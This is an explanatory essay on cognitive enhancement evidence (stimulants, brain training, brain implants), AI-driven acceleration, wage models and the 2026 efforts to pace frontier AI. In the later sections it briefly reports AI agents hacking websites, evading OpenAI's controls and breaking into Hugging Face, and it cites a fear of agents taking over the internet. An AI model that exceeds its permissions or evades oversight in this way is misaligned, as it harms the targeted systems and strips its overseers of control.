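If one randomly chosen person took methylphenidate and another took a placebo, the person on methylphenidate would do better about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 times if the drug had no effect.

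A gain this small could still matter in a competition. Suppose a university admits the top 10 per cent of applicants, and a few applicants gain 0.21 standard deviations on the entrance exam. About 14 per cent of those few would get in, instead of 10 per cent. If every applicant gained as much, the figure would return to 10 per cent.

Methylphenidate helped most with recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42). It had no clear effect on switching between tasks or spatial memory. Modafinil clearly improved only one ability, updating working memory (0.28).

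The true averages may be lower, because Roberts and colleagues had to leave out 22 papers that lacked usable data, and many of those had found no effect. Estimates have already fallen a long way. An earlier analysis, cited in the 2015 review *Pills or Push-Ups?*, put methylphenidate's effect on memory at 1.4, more than three times the later figure for recall.

Roberts and colleagues went too far in concluding that dextroamphetamine "produces no improvements in cognition". The average effect they found for it is the same as for methylphenidate, but results varied so much between studies that the drug might do nothing or might work twice as well as that average suggests.

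### More effort, worse moves

In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave people a problem closer to a difficult job than remembering a list of words. Participants saw items with different weights and values, and had to choose the most valuable combination that a knapsack could carry. Suppose the knapsack holds 10 kilos, and the items are one of 6 kilos worth $9 and two of 5 kilos worth $7 each. The best choice is the two 5-kilo items, which are worth $14 together. The 6-kilo item has the most value per kilo, but it leaves no room for either of the others. With more items, there are soon too many combinations to check, so people need a systematic approach. Planning a delivery route is difficult for the same reason.

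Forty people aged 18 to 35 each took all three drugs and a placebo, in sessions at least a week apart. Neither they nor the experimenters knew which pill was which. On methylphenidate, participants spent about 29 seconds longer on each attempt than on placebo and moved items in or out of the knapsack six more times. Dextroamphetamine had similar effects, while the increases on modafinil were too small to rule out chance.

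The extra work didn't improve the results. Participants still found the best combination about half the time, and their knapsacks were worth slightly less on average than when they took the placebo. Each move added less value, apparently because people began with a more random selection of items.

People whose moves had been better than average on the placebo tended to make worse moves than average on the drugs, and those who had been below average tended to rise above it. Chance alone can bring a high scorer closer to the average the next time, but it shouldn't push that person below it. The trial tested only a single high dose in 40 young people, though, and the loss in value was tiny. It is better evidence that the drugs don't help with such problems than that they do much harm.

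*Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (Sambeth, Toth and Blokland, 2025) most closely tests the benefit students hope for. Seventy-five students spent 35 minutes studying four short texts and took an exam on them the next day. One group took methylphenidate before studying, another took it before the exam, and the third took only placebos. The groups averaged 39.4, 40.9 and 37.8 points out of 72, respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant.

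The title overstates these results. The two groups that took the drug scored about 0.16 and 0.36 standard deviations above the placebo group, roughly as one would expect from Roberts and colleagues. A trial with about 25 people in each group can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, so the students may have gained a little or nothing.

*Enhancement stimulants* describes a trial of Adderall, a mixture of amphetamines, that found no effect on any of its many measures of thinking. The trial was only large enough to detect a medium effect, so it too could have missed a small one.

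Many users are convinced that the drugs work much better than this. Roberts and colleagues mention earlier evidence that stimulants may make people overestimate their performance, as METR's programmers did when using AI. Users may also be tired, unlike the volunteers in these studies, and the same earlier work found that modafinil helped people more when they had gone without sleep. Getting back to nearly normal could be very valuable for a doctor at the end of a night shift, but it doesn't raise performance above normal.

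### Training and transfer

People who practise a mental task nearly always get better at it. Improvement at other tasks, which researchers call transfer, is much harder to achieve. In 1980 the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson and two colleagues described a student who had practised remembering digits for more than 230 hours. The number he could remember rose from 7 to 79, mostly because he treated the digits as running times. When the researchers switched to letters, he could remember only about six.

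Hopes that memory training would improve other abilities rose in 2008, when Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that practice at a working-memory task had improved people's reasoning. In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme combined the results of 87 publications on working-memory training. People got better at similar memory tasks, but showed no convincing gain in reasoning when the comparison group had also done some kind of training. The comparison group needs training too because people who expect to improve may try harder on the final test.

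The first results of ACTIVE, the largest trial of brain training in healthy older people, came out in 2002. The researchers randomly divided 2,802 Americans aged 65 and over into four groups. Three groups had up to ten sessions of training, one in memory, one in reasoning and one in speed of processing, and the fourth had none. In the speed training, people looked for things in increasingly complex scenes, shown on a screen for shorter and shorter times. Afterwards, 87 per cent of the speed group, 74 per cent of the reasoning group and 26 per cent of the memory group had reliably improved at the skill they had practised. The gains in speed and reasoning were still measurable ten years later.

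Researchers disagree about whether the training helped with anything else. Gross, Rebok and Boot (2019), in *Novel Findings Two Decades Following Cognitive Training*, wrote that brain training usually fails to improve untrained abilities or everyday life. *Effects of Computerized Cognitive Training on Vesicular Acetylcholine Transporter Levels* argues the opposite about speed training, citing among other things a study in which trained drivers caused 48 per cent fewer collisions. Both could be right, because drivers have to notice things quickly at the edge of a busy scene, which is much closer to the trained task than writing a report is.

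In the latest follow-up, *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*, Coe, Miller and colleagues (2026) searched the medical insurance claims of 2,021 participants for dementia diagnoses. Nearly half of the untrained group, 239 of 491 people, received one within 20 years. None of the three kinds of training made a significant difference overall.

Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Cognitive Speed Training Linked to Lower Dementia Incidence* (2026) reported a lower rate of dementia diagnoses among members of the speed group who had booster sessions about one and three years after the original training. Their rate was about three quarters of the untrained group's (95 per cent range 0.59 to 0.95). People who had speed training without boosters did no better than the untrained group.

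This comparison favors the boosters, because only people who had completed at least eight of the ten original sessions could have them, and people who attend reliably may be healthier to begin with. A fairer comparison includes only those who qualified, since the researchers chose among them at random. Within that group, people assigned to boosters received diagnoses at 0.81 times the rate of the others, with a range of 0.66 to 1.0, which is at the edge of statistical significance. Coe and colleagues also left the boosters out of their registered analysis plan. They call this an oversight, and the boosters had indeed been part of the trial from the start.

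If speed training does delay dementia, that would greatly benefit an 85-year-old but would not help a healthy 30-year-old keep up with better-enhanced rivals or AI.

Ordinary schooling has a better record than brain training. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 sets of data on more than 600,000 people. Clever children tend to stay at school longer, so the researchers used only studies that could allow for this, for instance by looking at reforms that raised the school-leaving age. Each extra year of education added roughly 1 to 5 IQ points. Methylphenidate's average effect would be about 3 points on the same scale, but a pill wears off within hours, while much of the benefit of schooling appeared to last into old age. However, each gain from schooling takes a year, and some of it may come from familiarity with the kinds of questions used in tests.

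### What implants do for patients

Most implanted brain–computer interfaces record signals from the part of the brain that controls movement. A computer learns which signals appear when a patient tries to move a hand or say a word, and turns them into cursor movements or speech.

Implants that restore speech have improved quickly. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported that a woman who could no longer speak clearly because of ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles, could communicate at 62 words a minute, though the computer got about one word in four wrong. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man with the same disease who has used his implant every day for two years without researchers there to run it, and who can work full time. This is a wonderful result for him, but people without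 ALS talk at about 150 words a minute without surgery.

Neuralink's trials had 21 participants by 28 January 2026, two years after its first implant. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, a French guide to the company's announcements, still gave that as the latest count on 30 October. The company has opened trials in the United States, Canada, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. No regulator has approved the implant for general use.

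According to Neuralink's own figures, an able-bodied person with a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits a second in the company's cursor test. Neuralink says several participants with its implant have reached that range, and one passed 10 in his first week. It says others have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining that they were moving their fingers. The company also reports no serious harm from the device, though some of the threads in its first patient's implant pulled back from where surgeons had placed them.

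In July 2026 Neuralink released a video of a participant steering a wheelchair by thought. 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026) points out that the video shows what is feasible, but that the company still has to provide fuller evidence of safety, reliability and benefit.

Other companies also started with patients. Blackrock Neurotech makes implants that help people with brain and spinal cord conditions communicate and move, according to The Transmitter's *Building brain-computer interfaces at a neurotech company* (2026). Synchron places its device in a blood vessel, which avoids cutting into the brain.

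Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, wants to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, send and receive information with methods such as ultrasound, and "avoid implants into brain tissue", according to a company statement quoted in Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026). This approach could make the technology much more attractive to healthy people. But when the company launched in January 2026, it had a research plan but no tested product, and it was thinking "in decades rather than years".

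No published trial shows that an implant has raised a healthy person above normal performance. The trials on Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page are for people with paralysis, severe speech problems or severe loss of vision. The participant who slightly beat the average mouse user comes closest to enhancement, but someone with a working hand could do nearly as well with an ordinary mouse.

Experiments on memory come closer to what enhancers hope for. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures begin, and some of these patients agree to take memory tests while the electrodes are in place. In 2018 Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues tested a system on 25 such patients. When it predicted that a patient was about to fail to store a word, it sent a brief current into the side of the brain. This raised the chance of recalling a word by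 about 15 per cent, so someone who normally remembered 4 words from a list of 12 would remember about 4.6.

The same year Robert Hampson and colleagues reported gains of about 35 per cent from a system that stimulated the hippocampus, a region important for memory, with patterns based on the patient's own brain activity. But in a 2016 study of 49 patients, Joshua Jacobs and colleagues had found that simpler stimulation of the hippocampus and a neighbouring region made memory worse. Epilepsy often damages memory, so the successes may have repaired a deficit. Nobody knows whether the same methods would improve a healthy memory, and it would be hard to justify brain surgery on healthy volunteers to find out.

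### Ten bits a second

A safe and painless implant might still do little for healthy people. At the end of 2024, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech argued in "The Unbearable Slowness of Being" that human thought runs at only about 10 bits a second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so 10 bits are enough to pick one option out of 1,024.

Zheng and Meister's simplest example is typing. A very fast typist manages 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Because a reader of English can often guess the next letter, each character carries only about one bit on average, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. They found similar rates in tasks that depend on movement, perception and memory. By contrast, they estimated that the senses take in about a billion bits a second.

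*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that Zheng and Meister counted the choice of key as information, but not how hard it was pressed, because only the choice changes the text. If people can make only about 10 bits' worth of such choices each second, their own thinking would limit how much they could send over a faster connection. They suggested, half in jest, that a Neuralink with a huge number of channels might eventually let people communicate about as fast as they already do by telephone.

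On this way of counting, a Neuralink participant who types 40 words a minute produces about 3.3 bits a second. An implant can therefore help a paralysed person enormously by bringing them closer to the normal rate, and give a healthy person almost nothing. (The company's cursor scores aren't directly comparable, because the targets in such a test are harder to predict than letters in a sentence.)

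The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in 2025 that the brain processes far more than 10 bits a second. Someone walking over rough ground constantly adjusts dozens of muscles in response to what they see and feel, mostly without noticing. This is a good objection to the claim that the whole brain is slow, but it lends less support to the case for implants for office work, because that work depends on the deliberate choices Zheng and Meister measured.

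A more serious difficulty is that they measured behaviour. A person who imagines a building may have far more detail in mind than they could describe in a minute, and a direct connection might one day transmit the picture itself. But it's not clear how much detail the picture contains, since most people can imagine a tiger without being able to say how many stripes it has.

If an AI system prepares a thousand good designs, a person needs only 10 bits to choose one, so 10 bits can be very useful. But the person still has to look at the designs before choosing, and can then select one with a click.

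Implants could eventually test the supposed limit directly. If people with implants learned to do some meaningful task at 50 or 100 bits a second, the limit would be wrong, at least for that task. Neuralink's best published scores are far below that.

### Who uses enhancement, and who feels pressure

*Prevalence of the use of prescription stimulants as “study drugs”* (Jones and Newton, 2024) combined ten surveys of almost 5,000 students, nearly all at British universities. Overall, 6.9 per cent said they had taken modafinil, methylphenidate or dextroamphetamine without a prescription at least once to help them study. Results from the individual surveys ranged from 0.2 to 18 per cent. The largest survey had the lowest figure, and leaving it out would raise the overall figure to 9.8 per cent.

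None of the ten used a representative sample, and the results depend heavily on who answers. Teodorini, Rycroft and Smith‐Spark (2024), in *Perceived cognitive performance in off‐prescription users of modafinil and methylphenidate*, advertised their survey on internet forums. Of the 249 respondents, 58 per cent had used at least one of the two drugs for enhancement, which is a very poor guide to how common such use is among people in general.

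Students may also hide their drug use. In one of the British surveys, 3.7 per cent admitted it when the researcher asked directly, but two indirect methods gave estimates of 7 and 16.6 per cent. Indirect methods prevent the researcher from knowing whether a particular student has used the drugs. For example, each student might secretly toss a coin, answering "yes" if it lands heads and truthfully if it lands tails. If 550 of 1,000 students say yes, about 500 of them did so because the coin landed heads. The other 50 come from the 500 or so who answered truthfully, so about 10 per cent of students have used the drugs.

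Jones and Newton suggest that 200,000 to 300,000 British students are using these drugs. But their surveys asked whether students had ever used them, so the estimate may include people who are not current users, such as someone who tried one pill before an exam three years ago. Use among adults in general seems to be lower. According to *The Issue of “Smart Drugs” on the Example of Modafinil*, about 2.1 per cent of American adults misused prescription stimulants in 2015, and some of them wanted to get high rather than work better.

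There is less evidence about the pressure to keep up. In 2008 the journal *Nature* polled 1,400 of its readers, and about a third said they would feel pressure to give their children enhancing drugs if other children at the school were taking them. Critics of enhancement predict this kind of indirect coercion. But the question was hypothetical, and readers who cared about the subject were probably more likely to take part.

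In a German survey of more than 1,100 surgeons, published by Andreas Franke and colleagues in 2013, about 9 per cent admitted that they had taken a prescription or illegal drug to improve their thinking. An indirect method gave an estimate near 20 per cent. Surgeons who felt more pressure to perform were more likely to have taken such drugs, but that pressure could have come from long hours and difficult operations rather than from colleagues' drug use.

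## 1970 to 2026: Expected pressure on work, institutions and governments

New technology can put a society under pressure even if nobody in it takes a pill or gets an implant. The best-known version of this claim is in *Future Shock* (1970), where the American writer Alvin Toffler argued that people become ill and disoriented when they go through "too much change in too short a time". He compared this to the culture shock of a traveller who can't go home.

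Toffler divided the last 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes of 62 years. People had spent the first 650 in caves, and most of the goods in daily use when he wrote had appeared only in the 800th. For medical evidence he relied on a scale by Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, which gives points for life changes, such as 100 for the death of a spouse and 50 for marriage. In a study of about 3,000 American sailors, the 10% with the most points had one and a half to two times as much illness as the 10% with the fewest.

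But people married and lost their spouses long before computers existed, so the study suggests that upheaval in private life is bad for health, not that fast technological change makes a whole society ill. Toffler was more persuasive about organizations. He thought large bureaucracies made decisions too slowly for a fast-changing world, and he wanted citizens to debate the future before technology determined it.

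In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also complained that governments move too slowly. He compared them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. In four years, AI had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

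### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse asked readers to imagine all the discoveries, inventions and political movements of the last hundred years squeezed into the ten years after 1925. In that decade, astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course.

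If people sped up too, history would take the same course, only faster. But people can't think, talk or learn ten times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offered a second version, in which technology develops at its real pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

Institutions also add delays. During the Covid pandemic, the US drug regulator held a key meeting about the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Lawmaking takes longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT, and the law came into force in August 2024. If change were ten times faster, as much would have happened in those 40 months as happens in 33 years at the present pace. Societies also learn by trying policies and watching their effects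 over decades, and faster research can't shorten that wait.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely once AI can replace human researchers. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, and they estimate that the total thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast. If AI did a thousandth as much research as people and that amount grew 25-fold a year, it would overtake them in a little over two years. A year after that, it would do about 25 times as much research as people. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, to speed up less.

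This unevenness weakens the comparison with 1925. A century's worth of progress in mathematics in a decade would not bring a century's worth of new medicines, and people would have more time to respond where progress still depended on experiments. Institutions can also act quickly, as the US Congress did in March 2020 when it passed an economic rescue package of about two trillion dollars within weeks. But Congress was responding to one emergency that everyone could see, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many emergencies to arrive together.

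They accept that superintelligent advisers could help with some of these decisions, but not with those made before such advisers exist. For example, countries may find it easier to agree to share power while nobody knows who will come out ahead.

### Wages that rise and then fall

Robin Hanson worked out in the late 1990s how machines might first raise wages and then reduce them. Machines that do some jobs cheaply raise demand for the work that still requires people, but machines can also take over that work. Hanson expected the first effect to be stronger initially and the second to become stronger eventually.

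Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes the extreme case. An "em" is a scan of a particular person's brain that runs on a computer and can do whatever that person could do. Once a good lawyer has been scanned, anyone with the right hardware can run a thousand copies of her. Competition between copies drives their pay down to roughly the cost of running them. If that is a dollar an hour, a human lawyer can't charge much more for the same work. Hanson expected people to live on their investments, which could make them rich because the economy would grow extremely fast. Anyone who owned nothing would depend on other people's generosity.

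Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's 2024 paper "Scenarios for the Transition to AGI" has a more general model, in which machines gradually learn to do more complex tasks. In a simplified version, there are 100 machines for every worker, and everything the economy makes requires 100 tasks. Buyers spend equally on each task, and a machine does as much as one person on any task it can do.

| Tasks that machines can do | Output per worker | Wage |
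|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 20 | 10 |
| 70 | 46 | 14 |
| 90 | 87 | 9 |
| 95 | 97 | 5 |
| 100 | 101 | 1 |

At first, workers move to the tasks that machines can't do, and earn more because everything else has become plentiful. Later, too many workers compete for the few remaining tasks. When machines can do the last task, a worker is worth the same as one machine. The economy produces about a hundred times as much as at the start, but nearly all the income goes to the machines' owners.

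Building more machines can delay the fall. With 1,000 machines per worker, the wage is about 69 instead of 9 when machines can do 90 tasks, though it still drops to 1 at the end. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. In their model, wages can keep rising forever if there are always enough harder tasks left for people, but they collapse if human abilities have a limit and machines reach it.

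The employment data of 2026 are consistent with the early part of this account, but also with other explanations. In August, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. According to TVN24, Jack Clark said in his October lecture in Bangkok that AI was already reducing employment in call centres and customer service, though he thought it might create jobs in research.

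Employers might also have hired fewer beginners because interest rates rose or because technology companies had overhired during the pandemic. A healthy labour market doesn't count against the model, because wages in the table are still higher when machines do 70 of the 100 tasks than when they do 50. Someone who looked only at wages would see no warning until machines were doing most of the tasks.

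### Handing over decisions

Competition could push firms and governments to let machines make decisions before anyone thinks the machines are ready. For example, two hostile countries might each have a missile-warning system. A human officer takes ten minutes to check an alarm, and an AI system can respond in one. Both governments would prefer that both countries keep the officer, because acting on a false alarm could start a war. But if only one country does, its missiles may be destroyed while the officer is still checking. Ann and Bo face the same problem in their race to enhance themselves.

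The pressure to keep up is weaker when mistakes mostly hurt whoever makes them. A hospital that let an error-prone system prescribe drugs would face lawsuits and lose patients to slower competitors. The pressure is strongest where speed decides who wins, or where mistakes mostly hurt other people.

Stock trading shows both the danger and a remedy. By 2010, firms were letting computers make trades too fast for people to check. On 6 May that year, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 9 per cent and regained most of the loss within minutes. Regulators then required exchanges to pause trading in any share whose price moved too far too quickly. The rule applied to every firm, so none had to slow down alone, but nobody can impose such a rule on two rival countries.

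### How a small lead could grow

Suppose one company is six months ahead of its rival. If AI capability, on some agreed scale, doubles once a year, the leader's system is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If it doubles every two months, the leader's system is eight times as capable, and if it doubles every month, 64 times. Ord warns that rapid self-improvement could widen leads in this way and make a winner-takes-all outcome more likely. He also notes that larger jumps between releases would give society less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.

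Followers limit the leader's advantage by copying it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese AI companies to cyclists who ride behind the leader to save energy. The companies can train on the answers of American models, adopt methods that others have already shown to work, or steal secrets. The article estimates that China is six or seven months behind the United States and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't do this. A leader could make copying harder by keeping its best models to itself, but it would give up the revenue from selling them.

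The lead also shrinks if growth levels off, since the rival reaches the same plateau six months later. By then, the leader might have taken control of something it won't give back. But better software doesn't by itself give a company chips, electricity or an army. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across several democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties.

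### Slow adoption and the charge of distraction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that new inventions change the economy only as fast as people and organizations can adopt them. Their main example is electric power. Factories gained little for almost 40 years after the first power stations opened, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers.

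This is a strong objection to predictions that the whole economy will change within a year or two. Slow institutions also give some protection, since a drug that regulators haven't approved can't yet disrupt anyone's life. The objection is weaker for AI companies, which can start using a new model on the day they finish it. Slow adoption also doesn't protect people from machines that act without permission. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that its AI agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

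Other critics think talk of a singularity distracts from more important problems. In a 2015 essay for the website Edge, the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the singularity an urban legend. He worried more about people trusting "clueless" machines with decisions far beyond the machines' competence than about machines outsmarting people. This can happen without an intelligence explosion, and competition could make it worse, as in the case of the missile officer.

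Jaron Lanier used translation software as an example of the human work hidden inside machines. Such programs constantly need new examples from human translators, whose jobs seem obsolete only because nobody credits or pays them for those examples. He also objected to treating progress in AI as something that simply happens. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, made the same point by jokingly wishing that somebody could do something about it.

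Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran survey experiments on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain to test whether warnings about AI as a threat to human survival distract from its present harms. Their results, published in 2025, showed that reading such warnings made people more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about present harms such as bias and false information. This is good evidence about the public, but governments have limited time and money and may still neglect one problem while they work on another.

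### The efforts to slow down in 2026

Lanier's objection raises the practical question of whether companies and governments can choose to slow down when their competitors might not. Several tried to slow down in 2026, or at least promised to.

In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when AI above a specified level of capability may be developed in a given country or worldwide.

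The letter shows that many people inside the companies saw the trap they were in. But they risked little by signing it, because they asked only for an effort to create the means to slow down, not for a slowdown. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping announced no such effort at either of their summits that autumn.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower AI progress. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents like the one that broke into Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers from such weak models, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

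He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and that democratic countries coordinate limits and then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step at once but did not immediately slow down. According to ETV Bharat, METR was examining the company's data when the essay appeared. In November, METR concluded that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

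OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after agents had evaded its controls. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company said the pause had a "real competitive cost" and complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. If the pause did have that cost, a company can pause despite competition. But a company has its own reasons to stop when it can't control its agents, so this pause was easier than slowing down before anything had gone wrong.

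Anthropic's next step came closer to that harder test. On 30 November, 11 days after the company's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January and might postpone it again. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the company was moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and related work, while smaller research projects continued. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

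The delay was at least six weeks. If Anthropic lost six weeks every year but otherwise progressed at twice its old pace, it would still progress almost 1.8 times as fast as before. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* also notes that Amodei called the measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

Another of these experiments may matter more. When Anthropic finishes training a model that sets a new record for capability, it will wait 14 days before using that model to improve the next generation. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. If a round of self-improvement takes three months, a 14-day wait would lengthen it by about 15 per cent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by 67 to 100 per cent. A 60-day wait would also allow at most six rounds a year. By Ord's theorem, that rules out a finite-time singularity, though each round could still bring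 very large gains. The proposed law would exempt safety work. It would also apply only to much more capable models, so a company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

Critics thought all this was far from enough. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good safety practices and others copy them to attract staff and customers. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, on the blog thezvi, that a company leading the race to superintelligence also encourages others to speed up. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

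The US government mostly relied on promises. On 29 September, Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Two months later, Anthropic's Amodei was still asking for binding rules, because a single company that ignored voluntary ones could endanger everyone. On 30 November, OpenAI also called for shared standards so that cautious companies would not be at a disadvantage, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. Both companies had signed the accord, but they evidently didn't expect it to remove the pressure.

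Even binding American rules would not cover Chinese companies. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the Americans can lose only six or seven months of progress, whether quickly or gradually, before China catches up. That is less than the year or two Amodei hopes to gain. ChinaTalk replies that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have fewer new American models to learn from. This would probably add some time, but nobody knows how much. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than any American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown.

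In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits. In their statements, the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence" and Beijing calls it "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The channel could help if one country's AI agents broke into the other's infrastructure and each side had to show that it had not ordered an attack. But it doesn't slow AI development, and its value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers the reports.

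Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese account was vaguer and mentioned only Xi's wish for the two countries to keep AI under human control. If both governments keep to the agreement, it could preserve the missile officer's role. Neither can easily check the other's command centres, though, and an officer with 20 seconds to approve a machine's advice has little control over the decision.

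That same week, the US government tightened export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports. Trump's party had just lost both chambers of Congress, which may limit what he can promise. He and Xi were expected to meet again in Miami in December. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".
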